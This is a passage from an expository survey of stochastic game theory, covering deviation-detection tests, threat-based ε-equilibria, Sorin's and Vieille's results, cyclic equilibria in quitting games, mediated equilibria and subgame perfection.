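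When there are several recurrent states, player 2 counts player 1's actions separately in each. If player 1's action frequencies are close to the planned probabilities in every state, the long-run state frequencies are also close to those under the plan. Player 1's average payoff can then change only slightly.

A player who discounts future payoffs could not ignore 70,000 stages of cheating. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops tests that can stop at any stage. They compare the planned probabilities with those of a suspected deviation. If player 2 suspects that player 1 chooses Top with probability 0.6, player 2 starts with 1 and multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 after each Top and by 0.4/0.5 after each Bottom. As long as player 1 tosses a fair coin, the expected value of the product remains 1, and the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at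 most 1/100. If player 1 really chooses Top 60% of the time, the product typically reaches 100 after about 230 stages.

Player 2 rarely knows in advance how player 1 might deviate, so the paper also averages such products over a range of possible deviations. The same calculation works in a stochastic game, where the strategies for the current state give the probabilities at each stage.

### Why a small ε remains

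Thuijsman and Raghavan state that player 2 can detect player 1's deviations in the long run with probability at least 1 − ε. They obtain an ε-equilibrium because both players can still gain slightly without failing the frequency test. In the example, player 1 can choose Top 51% of the time and gain 0.01 without being punished.

Player 2 could remove this opportunity by reducing the tolerance as the number of observations grows, but an honest player 1 would still face some risk of punishment. If player 1's payoff is higher under the plan than under punishment, player 1 can avoid this risk by alternating between Top and Bottom instead of tossing the coin. The frequencies would then always be close to 1/2, and player 1 would gain slightly from the deviation.

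Punishing after a false alarm can also lower player 2's own payoff. If player 1 keeps tossing a fair coin, player 2 averages 5/4 by punishing and 3/2 by continuing to choose Left. The probability of a false alarm is at most 0.01, so ignoring one would raise player 2's expected payoff by at most 0.0025. *Test-then-Punish* (2026), which studies similar strategies in repeated games, notes that both false alarms and missed deviations can prevent the strategies from forming an equilibrium.

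All these gains tend to zero as α and δ do, so for any ε > 0 the players can choose a test that makes the strategies an ε-equilibrium. If x is pure in every recurrent state, the players do not need the test, and the construction gives a pure, exact equilibrium.

The one-state example also has an exact equilibrium with the same average payoffs. Player 1 alternates between Top and Bottom instead of tossing a coin, which keeps the frequencies the same and makes every deviation immediately visible. Player 2 always chooses Left, and each player punishes the other's first deviation forever. Player 2 would like to choose Right whenever Top is due, but player 1 would punish this by always choosing Top, which would reduce player 2's average to 1.

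### When threats produce an equilibrium

Thuijsman and Vrieze generalized this method in *The power of threats in stochastic games* (1999). Thuijsman's survey describes their sufficient conditions in terms of stationary strategies and the players' ability to observe and punish deviations.

In the equilibria above, the players follow a stationary plan x that pays player i an average of wᵢ(s) from state s. Let mᵢ(t) be the level to which the others can hold player i from state t. Punishment deters player i if, in every state s and for every action a,

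wᵢ(s) ≥ Σₜ p(t | s, a, x₋ᵢ) mᵢ(t),

where x₋ᵢ stands for the actions that the plan prescribes for the others. The right-hand side is the most player i can expect after deviating to a if punishment begins at the next stage. Deviations are observable if the plan uses pure actions in transient states and randomises only in recurrent states, where the players can test each other's frequencies. Together, these conditions give an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

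The plan need not consist of optimal strategies. In the Big Match, if player 1 always chooses Top and player 2 always tosses a fair coin, player 1's payoff is 1/2, which equals the value. But always choosing Top guarantees player 1 nothing on its own, so Thuijsman has player 1 monitor how often player 2 chooses each action. If the frequencies move too far from 1/2, player 1 switches to an ε-optimal strategy, such as Blackwell and Ferguson's. Player 2 then gains at most a small amount by abandoning the coin, and player 1 cannot gain at all against player 2's coin tosses.

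According to Thuijsman's survey, the threat approach established that ε-equilibria exist in several classes of games whose zero-sum solutions had long been known. These include switching-control games, ARAT games, and two-player games whose transition probabilities do not depend on the current state. The survey also lists games with absorbing states and games with three states, which were early steps towards Vieille's theorem for all two-player games.

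### Switching control with three or more players

Adding players does not necessarily make it harder to identify a deviator. If each player is supposed to toss their own coin, the others can check each player's frequencies separately. *Identifying the Deviator* (2022) proves a much more general result. Suppose a group of players would almost certainly reach a target if they all followed their prescribed strategies. If one player's deviation makes them miss it, an outside observer can identify that player with only a small probability of blaming someone innocent.

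The gap between maxmin and minmax is a greater obstacle. Flesch, Schoenmakers and Vrieze (2008), in *Stochastic Games on a Product State Space*, note that every ε-equilibrium must give each player at least their minmax minus ε. A player may need different strategies to achieve the minmax depending on what the opponents play, so there may be no single strategy that guarantees it. In the game with Near and Far, player 1 can get at least 3/4 against any pair of independent strategies, but only by knowing which pair the opponents use. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (2022) identifies the same gap as an obstacle to extending its own two-player method, which also relies on zero-sum games.

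The theorem on additive transitions mentioned earlier overcomes this obstacle for switching-control games. In games with additive transitions, a random draw selects the player whose action determines the next state. Switching control is the special case in which the draw always selects the same player in a given state. Since the theorem does not require additive payoffs, every switching-control game with three or more players has an exact equilibrium. The theorem also improves Thuijsman and Raghavan's two-player result by reducing ε to zero.

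Thuijsman and colleagues explain that the proof begins by ranking each player's actions. With vᵢ now denoting player i's minmax, an action a in state s is better for player i if it gives a larger value of

Σₜ pᵢ(t | s, a) vᵢ(t).

Additivity ensures that this ranking does not depend on what the other players do. The proof then restricts each player to their best actions and shows that no player's minmax is lower in this smaller game than in the original. In a switching-control game, the restriction affects only the player who controls the transition, because the other players' actions do not influence the next state and therefore tie.

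In the game with Near and Far, all actions tie, so the restriction removes none of them. The ranking alone therefore cannot produce an equilibrium. A game with one state has an equilibrium because the players can keep repeating an equilibrium of the single-stage game, which exists by Nash's theorem. With several states, the proof must also account for which states the players can reach and how they can punish deviations.

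Flesch and colleagues also prove that exact equilibria exist in product games, another class of games with simultaneous moves and any number of players. In a product game, each player has a separate state that only they can influence, and the state of the whole game is the list of these individual states. Payoffs may depend on all the states and actions. For example, several firms might each control their own production capacity while their profits depend on everyone's capacity and prices. The transition probabilities multiply instead of adding up, so the ranking argument does not apply. The proof instead relies on each player eventually settling in a set of individual states among which they can move freely. It requires these movements to be aperiodic, meaning that if a player randomises over all the actions that keep them in the set, then from some stage on they could be in any of its states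 at every stage.

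## General stochastic games, 1986 to 2026

Turn-based, ARAT, switching-control and product games all restrict how the players can influence the payoffs or transitions. Two-player games have ε-equilibria even without these restrictions, but the zero-sum solutions then serve mainly as punishments, and the players must find their plan another way. For three or more players, nobody knows whether ε-equilibria always exist.

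### Sorin's game

Fink's theorem gives an equilibrium for every discount factor β, so one might hope that the discounted equilibrium payoffs for β near 1 are close to the equilibrium payoffs for limiting averages. In two-player repeated games, they are. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) notes that the discounted equilibrium payoffs there converge to the set described by the folk theorem. In 1986, Sylvain Sorin published a stochastic game in which the two sets of payoffs have nothing in common. Choices matter in only one state:

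| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1, and the game continues | 1, 0 at this and every later stage |
| Bottom | 1, 0, and the game continues | 0, 2 at this and every later stage |

Both one-against-all games are variants of the Big Match. Player 1's value is 1/2, which player 1 can guarantee by tossing a fair coin at every stage. Player 2's value is 2/3, and player 1 can hold player 2 to this amount by choosing Top with probability 2/3.

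In the discounted game, player 1 chooses Top with probability 2/3, so Left and Right both give player 2 a payoff of 2/3. Player 2 chooses Right with probability (1 − β)/(2 − β), which makes player 1 indifferent between Top and Bottom. The payoffs are 1/2 and 2/3 for every β, so both players receive their values. Sorin's *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game* proved that these are the only equilibrium payoffs, both in the discounted game and in the game with a fixed number of stages.

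With average payoffs, the players must do better. Suppose that in some equilibrium the game had a positive probability of never ending. After some histories, it would be almost certain to continue forever. The two players' payoffs sum to 1 at every stage before the end, so after such a history their expected averages could sum to only slightly more than 1. But each player can still secure their value, to within any ε, and the values sum to 7/6. So in every equilibrium the game ends with probability 1.

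When the game ends, the payoffs are (1, 0) or (0, 2), so the expected payoffs lie on the line between these points. Since each player must receive at least their value, only the segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) remains. Sorin showed that every point on this segment is an equilibrium payoff for averages, but the discounted payoff (1/2, 2/3) is not on it.

### Two-player absorbing games

Sorin's game is an absorbing game, a game in which play can leave only one state. Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that every two-player absorbing game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Their proof starts from discounted equilibria, although the payoffs of these equilibria may be misleading.

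Take stationary discounted equilibria that converge to a pair of strategies (x, y) as β tends to 1, and let Gᵢ be the limit of player i's discounted payoffs. Each Gᵢ is at least player i's value for averages, because a discounted equilibrium gives each player at least their discounted value. Suppose player 2 abandons y for a stationary strategy that ends the game with probability 1. Then player 2 receives at most G₂, because the same deviation was unprofitable for every β and its payoff does not jump in the limit. The same holds for player 1. There are three cases:

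- If the game ends with probability 1 under (x, y), the average payoffs are G₁ and G₂. The players follow x and y, and punish each other if the game has not ended by some late stage.
- If the game never ends under (x, y) and each player i averages at least Gᵢ, the players follow x and y and test each other's action frequencies. Deviations that end the game do not pay, and the tests detect the others.
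- If the game never ends under (x, y) and one player averages less than their Gᵢ, the players need a different plan.

Sorin's game belongs to the last case. In the limit, player 1 chooses Top with probability 2/3 and player 2 always chooses Left, so player 1 averages 1/3, although G₁ = 1/2. The difference arises because player 2 chooses Right with a small probability in the discounted equilibria. For β near 1, about half of the discounted weight falls before the game ends, when player 1 gets 1/3 on average, and half falls afterwards, when player 1 gets 2/3. Only the later payoffs affect the limiting average. The players should therefore make sure the game ends, while player 1 keeps choosing Top with probability 2/3, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3.

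Player 2 cannot simply choose Right with the same small probability at every stage, because player 1 would then always choose Top and receive 1. Vrieze and Thuijsman instead use a strategy like Blackwell and Ferguson's. Player 2 keeps a score that starts at 0, adding 1/3 whenever player 1 chooses Top and subtracting 2/3 whenever player 1 chooses Bottom. If m is the score, or 0 when the score is negative, player 2 chooses Right with probability

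ε²(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If player 1 follows x, the score keeps returning to 0 or below, so the game ends with probability 1. If player 1 always chooses Top, the score rises steadily and Right becomes less and less likely. With ε = 0.01, the probability that the game ever ends is below 3%, and player 1 averages 0 if the game never ends. Player 2 has no reason to deviate, because Left and Right both give 2/3 against x.

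These strategies also work when the horizon is long but finite. A payoff vector is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, a single strategy profile yields these payoffs to within ε and is an ε-equilibrium in every discounted game with sufficiently patient players and every sufficiently long finite game. In Sorin's game, (2/3, 2/3) is a uniform equilibrium payoff, even though the only exact equilibrium payoff in each of these discounted and finite games is (1/2, 2/3). Players willing to forgo even very small gains can therefore reach quite different payoffs.

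### Vieille's theorem

Vrieze and Thuijsman wrote that they had good indications that their approach could be extended to all two-player games. In 2000, Vieille proved in *Two-Player Stochastic Games I* and a companion paper that every finite two-player stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff.

With many states, the players may spend a long time in one group of states before a rare event takes them to another. Vieille simplifies the game by replacing such groups. Let vᵢ be the value of player i's one-against-all game. Given a stationary plan and a group of states, player i's punishment level is the highest expected value of vᵢ at the next stage that player i could achieve with any action in any state of the group while the opponent follows the plan.

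A group of states is solvable if the players can stay in it forever and receive at least their punishment levels. They must be able to move between its states through small changes to the plan, and they may divide their time among parts of the group to obtain the right average payoffs. Frequency tests and threats deter deviations. Vieille replaces every solvable group with absorbing states whose payoffs are these averages.

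A group is controlled if the players can leave it in an agreed way and their expected values after leaving are at least their punishment levels. To leave, one player may occasionally choose an action that leads out of the group, or both may have to choose unusual actions at the same stage. Vieille replaces a controlled group with states in which the players have no choices and play leaves at random in the agreed way. If the players could still choose actions in these states, they could use those actions to coordinate later random choices in ways the original game might not allow.

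The non-absorbing state in Sorin's game is a controlled group. Suppose player 1 chooses Top with probability x, while player 2 normally chooses Left and occasionally leaves by choosing Right. Leaving gives players 1 and 2 expected payoffs of x and 2(1 − x), respectively. Player 1's punishment level is 1/2, and player 2's is the larger of 2/3 and 2(1 − x). Both players get at least their punishment levels exactly when x is between 1/2 and 2/3, and these values of x give the whole segment of average equilibrium payoffs. Player 2 can choose Right with a sufficiently small constant probability, so that the game usually lasts long enough to check how often player 1 chooses Top.

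Before making these replacements, Vieille adds constants so that all of player 1's payoffs are negative and all of player 2's are positive. After the replacements, Vieille sets the payoffs in the remaining non-absorbing states to 0, so player 2 wants the game to reach an absorbing state and player 1 does not. The construction ensures that player 2 has a stationary strategy that leads to an absorbing state with probability 1, whatever stationary strategy player 1 uses. The companion paper proves that all games of this kind have equilibrium payoffs, and each equilibrium payoff of the constructed game is also an equilibrium payoff of the original game.

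Zero-sum values determine the punishment levels throughout this proof, and the players punish using Mertens and Neyman's ε-optimal strategies. Vieille also uses limits of discounted optimal strategies to find the controlled groups. Unlike in Thuijsman and Raghavan's theorem, however, the players do not generally follow the optimal strategies from their own one-against-all games.

### Three players who take turns

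In 1997, János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze published a three-player absorbing game that requires a new kind of equilibrium. At each stage, every player chooses Continue or Quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits. Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium* gives the following payoffs.

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
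| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody, ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs for a single quitter are the same as in the earlier game with Stay and Exit, but here every player's choice takes effect, rather than only that of a player selected by chance.

The punishers do not need a shared coin in this game. If player 2 quits and player 3 tosses a fair coin, player 1 gets 1/2 from either action. Player 1 can also guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin, so the maxmin and the minmax are both 1/2. Threats still do not support the obvious plans.

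Suppose first that all players use the optimal strategies from their one-against-all games and toss coins. Each player's expected payoff is then 6/7, but player 1 would get 4/3 by always continuing. The others cannot tell from a Continue at the first stage that player 1 has deviated, because a coin toss could have produced it, and the game then ends at that stage with probability 3/4.

The players could instead agree that only player 1 ever quits, which gives payoffs of 1, 3 and 0. Player 3 would then quit first to get 1. The other players cannot deter this with a threat, because the game ends when player 3 quits.

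If all three players quit with the same small probability at every stage, each has an expected payoff of about 4/3. But player 1 could get about 3/2 by never quitting. The game usually ends before the others have enough evidence to distinguish a player who never quits from one who quits very rarely.

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that the game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε. They found an equilibrium in which the players take turns tossing a coin to decide whether to quit. Player 1 tosses at the first stage, player 2 at the second, player 3 at the third, and then the cycle repeats. At each stage, the other two players continue.

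| Whose turn it is | Payoffs if that player quits | Expected payoffs before the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Player 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Player 3 | 3, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |

When it is player 1's turn, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 from continuing. Player 2 expects 2 from continuing but would get only 1/2 by quitting. Player 3 expects 1 from either action. The same holds at the other stages with the roles rotated, so no player gains from any finite number of deviations. The game ends with probability 1 even if one player deviates forever, so infinitely many deviations do not help either. The players do not need threats and have to remember only whose turn it is.

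Solan describes the equilibrium payoffs geometrically. When one player quits alone, the three players' payoffs sum to 4, and the three possible payoff vectors are the corners of a triangle. The points in it that give every player at least 1 form a smaller triangle, with corners (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1), and the equilibrium payoffs are the points on its edges. An interior point such as (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) is not an equilibrium payoff, because every player would rather continue than quit and get 1, but if nobody quits, the game never ends and everyone gets 0.

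### From three players to four

In 1999, Solan proved that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. The proof follows Vrieze and Thuijsman's, but first caps each player's payoff before absorption at their minmax value. Without the cap, a high payoff before absorption could compensate a player for a low payoff afterwards in a limit of discounted equilibria.

A discounted equilibrium of the modified game still gives every player at least approximately their minmax. The payoffs after the end, if they have any weight in the limit, must therefore give every player at least as much as the whole equilibrium does. In games with the same structure as the cyclic game, the smaller triangle is therefore not empty, and the players can take turns along its edges. For other three-player absorbing games, a combinatorial argument shows that if no cycle works, the players can end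 the game by a method that tests and threats can enforce.

With four players, there may be no suitable cycle. The earlier existence proofs all used equilibria in which the players stay close to one stationary plan, test each other and punish anyone who fails a test. Solan and Vieille constructed a four-player game that has no equilibrium of this form. They developed a different approach for quitting games, in which any number of players choose between Continue and Quit, and everyone gets 0 until somebody quits.

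Solan and Vieille's theorem assumes that a player who quits alone receives 1 and that a player who quits with others receives at most 1. The cyclic game satisfies both conditions. To prove the theorem, they look for an infinite sequence of payoff vectors, each an approximate equilibrium payoff of a one-stage game in which continuing yields the next vector. The players then follow the equilibria of these one-stage games in order. Small gains at many stages might add up, so Solan and Vieille also have to show that no player can accumulate a large gain. If they cannot show this, some player can quit alone and give everyone at least 1, and the game has a stationary ε-equilibrium instead. The theorem yields a cyclic ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, but the cycle may become longer as ε shrinks.

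### Adding a mediator

The players can avoid many of these problems if a mediator makes the random choices for them. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a mediator sends the players private messages at every stage. The mediator does not need to observe the play.

The first step of the proof is to find a profile that gives every player a high payoff. No player can gain by deviating from it once if the others then punish that player forever. This profile may require random choices that the players could not check. The mediator therefore draws the actions and privately recommends one to each player. Since the mediator does not know what has happened, each message contains a recommendation for every possible history. At the next stage, the mediator reveals the previous recommendations to everyone,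 so the players immediately notice if somebody has disobeyed.

At each stage of the cyclic game, for example, a mediator could with a small probability tell a randomly chosen player to quit, and otherwise tell everyone to continue. Each player's expected payoff is then 4/3. A player told to continue would get only about 1 by quitting. A player told to quit gets 1 by obeying and only 1/2 by refusing, because the others learn of the refusal at the next stage and punish it. The players cannot achieve the payoff (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) in an equilibrium without the mediator.

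The recommendations must be private. If player 3 knew that player 1 was about to quit, player 3 would quit too and get 1 instead of 0.

Solan asks whether a single message to each player before the game starts is enough. Solan and Rakesh Vohra showed that it is for absorbing games, but the 2003 chapter leaves the general question open. Other work replaces the mediator with a random signal that all players see at every stage, and the resulting equilibrium is called a sunspot equilibrium. In *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, Munk and Solan prove that sunspot ε-equilibria exist in two classes of absorbing games with any number of players.

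### Martin's theorem for simultaneous moves

In 1998, Donald Martin proved that every two-player zero-sum game with simultaneous moves has a value if the players choose from finite sets of actions at every stage and the payoff is a bounded, Borel-measurable function of the infinite play. The players may need to randomise. Such payoffs are much more general than the average payoffs and payoffs at the end considered so far in this section.

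The proof turns the question into one about a turn-based game. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that we want to know whether player 1 can guarantee c. The auxiliary game starts with the number c and repeats the following steps:

1. Player 1 assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of actions. The matrix of these numbers must have a value at least equal to the current number.
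2. Player 2 chooses a pair of actions to which player 1 has assigned a positive number. This becomes the new current number.

Player 1 wins the auxiliary game if the chosen actions form a play whose payoff is at least the upper limit of the current numbers. Martin's 1975 theorem implies that one of the players has a winning strategy.

If player 1 wins the auxiliary game, player 1 can guarantee c in the original game by playing an optimal mixed action in the current matrix at every stage. The expected value of the current number never falls, so the expected value of its limit is at least c, and on every play the payoff is at least the limit. If the current number reaches 0, player 1 has nothing more to guarantee, because payoffs are never negative. If player 2 wins the auxiliary game, then for every ε > 0 player 2 can hold player 1's payoff in the original game to at most c + ε, though the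 proof is longer.

### Equilibria with general payoffs

Martin's theorem and its extension to random transitions ensure that one-against-all games have values. Whether the original game also has an equilibrium depends on the number of players, the states and the payoffs. The following table gives the hypotheses of the main results, all of which assume finite action sets and bounded, Borel-measurable payoffs.

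| Players | States | Further condition on payoffs | What exists for every ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely or countably many | One | Prefix-independent | An ε-equilibrium |
| Two | One non-absorbing state | Prefix-independent | An ε-equilibrium |
| Two | Finitely many | Shift-invariant | An ε-equilibrium |
| Finitely many | Countably many | None | An ε-equilibrium with a mediator, and an ε-equilibrium after at least one history |

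Galit Ashkenazi-Golan, János Flesch, Arkadi Predtetchinski and Eilon Solan proved the result for games with one state in 2021 and 2022. They call prefix-independent payoffs tail-measurable. With finitely many players, the result also follows from the theorem in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* that some strategy profile gives every player at least their minmax value minus ε after every history.

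When the players follow such a profile, each player's expected payoff given the history converges, with probability 1, to the payoff of the actual play. This expectation never falls below the player's minmax value minus ε, so almost every play gives every player at least that much. The players can pick one such play in advance and enforce it by threats, as in the folk theorem.

These threats may not be enough in games with several states. Flesch and Solan solved this problem for two players in 2022, building on Vieille's theorem, but their proof needs payoffs to be shift-invariant, meaning that deleting finitely many stages from the beginning of the play doesn't change them. The upper limit of a player's average payoff over even-numbered stages is prefix-independent but not shift-invariant, because deleting the first stage turns the even-numbered stages into odd-numbered ones. In absorbing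 games, prefix-independence is enough, and the proof can use Vrieze and Thuijsman's theorem instead of Vieille's.

*Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* also proves that a game with finitely many players and general payoffs has an ε-equilibrium after at least one history. This history need not be the start of the game, and the players may have no reason to follow it. Adding a mediator removes this limitation.

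### The position in late 2026

*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) lists two-player games, three-player absorbing games and Thuijsman and Raghavan's turn-based games among the finite games known to have uniform equilibrium payoffs. It is still unknown whether every finite stochastic game has such a payoff.

Neyman also shows why uniform equilibria are useful when players do not know exactly how much the others care about the future. For example, countries negotiating over climate policy may discount future harm at different rates. Neyman considers players who evaluate a stream of payoffs by a weighted average whose weights never increase over time. Discounted payoffs and averages over a fixed number of stages both have this form.

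If a finite game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, then for every ε > 0 we can divide the possible lists of weights for the players into finitely many overlapping groups, each with a strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium for all the weights in the group and whose payoffs vary by at most ε within it. Small mistakes about the players' patience therefore have little effect. The result holds for every finite turn-based game. With a mediator, it holds for every finite stochastic game, and the strategies can change continuously with the weights.

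Simultaneous moves cause difficulties even when the players have simple goals. In a concurrent reachability game, all players move at once, and each wants the play to reach one of certain target states. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that nobody knows whether ε-equilibria always exist in these games for any number of players. If the players move one at a time, exact equilibria exist by the results of Chatterjee and colleagues.

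Researchers made progress on stopping games in November 2026. In a stopping game, the players observe new information at every stage and decide whether to stop. The game ends when somebody stops, and the payoffs may depend on the stage, the information and who stopped. A quitting game is a stopping game in which the players observe nothing new and the payoffs depend only on who stopped. Eran Shmaya and Solan had proved in 2004 that two-player stopping games have ε-equilibria.

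Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, prove the same for every three-player stopping game whose largest possible payoff in absolute value has a finite expectation. When the players need to take turns, the proof uses a cycle like the one Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze found in 1997.

For more than three players, Simon and colleagues require that the players never run out of new random information. An endless series of fair coin tosses satisfies this condition. The players can wait for a block of tosses and use the results as a public signal, so they can play a sunspot equilibrium without an outside device. The condition fails if the probability of heads is 1/2 on the first toss, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. There is about a 29% chance that no toss ever comes up heads, and in that case the later tosses provide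 almost no randomness.

Quitting games do not satisfy the condition either, and Simon and colleagues do not know whether ε-equilibria always exist without it when there are more than three players. The three-player result also depends on play in discrete stages. If players can stop at any moment in continuous time, some three-player games have no ε-equilibrium for small ε, even when payoffs are constant over time.

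## Punishments that players would carry out, 2003 to 2017

Players may be reluctant to carry out threats that ignore their own payoffs. Flesch and colleagues raise this objection to Mertens and Neyman's construction in their paper on lower-semicontinuous payoffs. Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2010) raise it against Thuijsman and Raghavan's construction in *Subgame Perfection in Positive Recursive Games with Perfect Information*.

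*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car park whose entrance is too narrow for two cars to pass. The drivers agree on who goes first, and they agree that if anyone goes out of turn, all the others will stop for ever. This is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who went out of turn would end up stuck. But if somebody did go out of turn, the other drivers would rather drive on than stay stuck themselves.

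### Subgame-perfect equilibria

In 1965, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter kind of equilibrium that excludes such threats. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after a finite history. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium if it is an ε-equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach when they follow the profile. When ε = 0, the profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

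If players move one at a time and the game has finitely many stages, backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium. We choose the best action for whoever moves last, then for whoever moves just before, and so on back to the start. An endless game has no last move to start from, and Mertens and Neyman's argument does not solve this problem. *Infinite subgame perfect equilibrium in the Hausdorff difference hierarchy* (Le Roux, 2018) quotes Mertens's remark that subgame perfection "is a completely different issue".

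In zero-sum games, players have no reason to abandon a punishment, because punishing the opponent is the same as maximising one's own payoff. Two strategies that are nearly optimal after every history therefore form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium. In other games, the players may need to choose threats that they would be willing to carry out.

In the two-state game used to illustrate the 1997 theorem, player 1 loses 1/2 on average by punishing player 2. Top ends that game with payoffs 2 and 1, while Bottom ends it with 3 and −1 half of the time and otherwise leads to state 2, where player 2 can return or stay for 0. The following rules give a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium:

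- Normally, player 2 returns to state 1 and player 1 chooses Top.
- If player 1 chooses Bottom instead and the game reaches state 2, player 2 stays there for ever.
- If player 2 breaks off this punishment and returns to state 1, player 1 chooses Bottom once. If the game then reaches state 2, the players go back to normal.

Player 2 has no reason to break off the punishment. Doing so would give player 2 −1 or, after a return to normal, 1, with equal probability, which averages 0, the same as staying. Player 1 then prefers Bottom, which gives 3 or 2 with equal probability, to Top, which gives 2 for certain. But under normal play, Bottom gives player 1 only 3/2 on average, because player 2 would respond by staying in state 2.

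### A game in which pure threats fail

Vieille and Solan, in *Deterministic multi-player Dynkin games* (2003), gave an example in which no pure threats can be made credible in this way. Two players take turns, starting with player 1, and whoever has the move can stop the game or continue.

| Who stops | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 | −2 | 1 |
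| Nobody, ever | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 would like the game to continue forever. Player 2 would rather stop it than let that happen, but would most like player 1 to stop it.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 stops immediately and player 2 threatens to stop at every turn. Player 1 gets −1 and would get −2 by continuing, while player 2 gets 2, the highest payoff in the game. If player 1 does continue, player 2 gets 1 by carrying out the threat, but would get 2 by also continuing if player 1 then stopped.

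No pure profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium when ε is less than 1. To see this, suppose that there is one.

1. After every history, somebody must eventually stop. Otherwise player 2 would get 0 and could gain 1 by stopping.
2. Player 2 can never plan to stop. Suppose player 2 plans to stop at stage t, and consider who would stop first if the game continued beyond t. It could not be player 2, because player 1 would gain 1 by stopping one stage earlier. So it would be player 1, and player 2 would therefore gain 1 by continuing at stage t.
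3. Since player 2 never stops, player 1 must do so. But player 1 could then gain 1 by never stopping, which is a contradiction.

### Threats carried out with a small probability

The players can avoid this problem by randomising. Suppose player 1 always stops and player 2 stops with probability ε at each turn. Player 1 cannot gain by continuing, because if player 1 continued forever, player 2 would eventually stop with probability 1, and player 1 would get −2. On each of its turns, player 2 expects 2 − ε and could get 2 by continuing for certain, a gain of only ε. These strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium.

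Vieille and Solan proved that subgame-perfect ε-equilibria exist in all games of this type, with any number of players who move in a fixed order. The result also holds when a decision to stop takes effect only with some probability. The players' strategies depend only on the stage and are pure except in degenerate cases.

The threat in the example is still rather weak. Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2014), in *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon*, point out that if player 2 uses a lottery to choose an action and the lottery selects "stop", player 2 would prefer to ignore it, because stopping gives 1 and continuing gives 2. The profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium only because the lottery rarely selects "stop".

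They therefore define a strong subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, in which every action that a player chooses with positive probability must give a payoff within ε of the best reply's. The stopping game has no such equilibrium when ε is below 1/7. The proof examines an arbitrary subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium.

Player 2's expected payoff is always at least 1 − ε, because player 2 can stop at the next opportunity. Suppose that, at one of player 1's turns, player 1 would eventually stop with probability at most ε. For player 2 to expect 1 − ε, player 2 would have to stop with probability at least 1 − 3ε. Player 1 would then expect at most −2(1 − 3ε), which is less than −1 − ε, and would gain more than ε by stopping immediately. So whenever player 1 has the move, player 1 eventually stops with probability more than ε. This bound holds however long the game has lasted, so somebody stops with probability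 1.

Player 2 gets 3 more than player 1, whoever stops. At player 1's turns, player 1 expects at least −1 − ε, so player 2 expects at least 2 − ε. Player 2 can always reach such a turn by continuing, so player 2 expects at least 2 − 2ε at player 2's turns. Stopping gives player 2 only 1, so in a strong equilibrium player 2 could never stop, and player 1 would then never stop either.

### Removing moves that players would not make

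If every player simply wins or loses, randomisation is unnecessary. Michael Ummels proved that every turn-based game without chance moves has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player wants the play to belong to a given Borel set. The players' winning sets may overlap. As Flesch and colleagues describe in their 2010 paper on lower-semicontinuous payoffs, the proof repeatedly removes moves from the game:

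1. Find every history after which some player has a winning strategy.
2. Make these players follow winning strategies, and delete the moves that this rules out.
3. Look for new winning strategies in the smaller game, and repeat until nothing changes.

In Brice's example, two people must sign a document. Player 1 decides when to sign, if ever, and player 2 can then do the same. Both win if both sign, and otherwise both lose. If neither intends to sign, their plans form a Nash equilibrium, because neither can win by changing only their own plan. But once player 1 has signed, player 2 can win by signing, so the procedure deletes player 2's option of refusing. In the smaller game, player 1 can win by signing, so the procedure deletes player 1's option of refusing too, and both sign.

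When no more moves can be deleted, the players punish using only the remaining moves, so no punisher has to give up a certain win. A player who makes a deleted move gains nothing, because that player was already going to win.

Vieille and Solan's game has three outcomes, which the two players rank differently. Player 1 likes "nobody stops" best, then "player 1 stops", then "player 2 stops". Player 2 likes "player 1 stops" best, then "player 2 stops", then "nobody stops". Le Roux shows that this pattern of preferences is what prevents pure subgame-perfect equilibria in a large class of games. These games can have any number of players, but no player is indifferent between two outcomes or can find an endless sequence of better and better ones. In this class, a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if no two players rank any three outcomes in this way.

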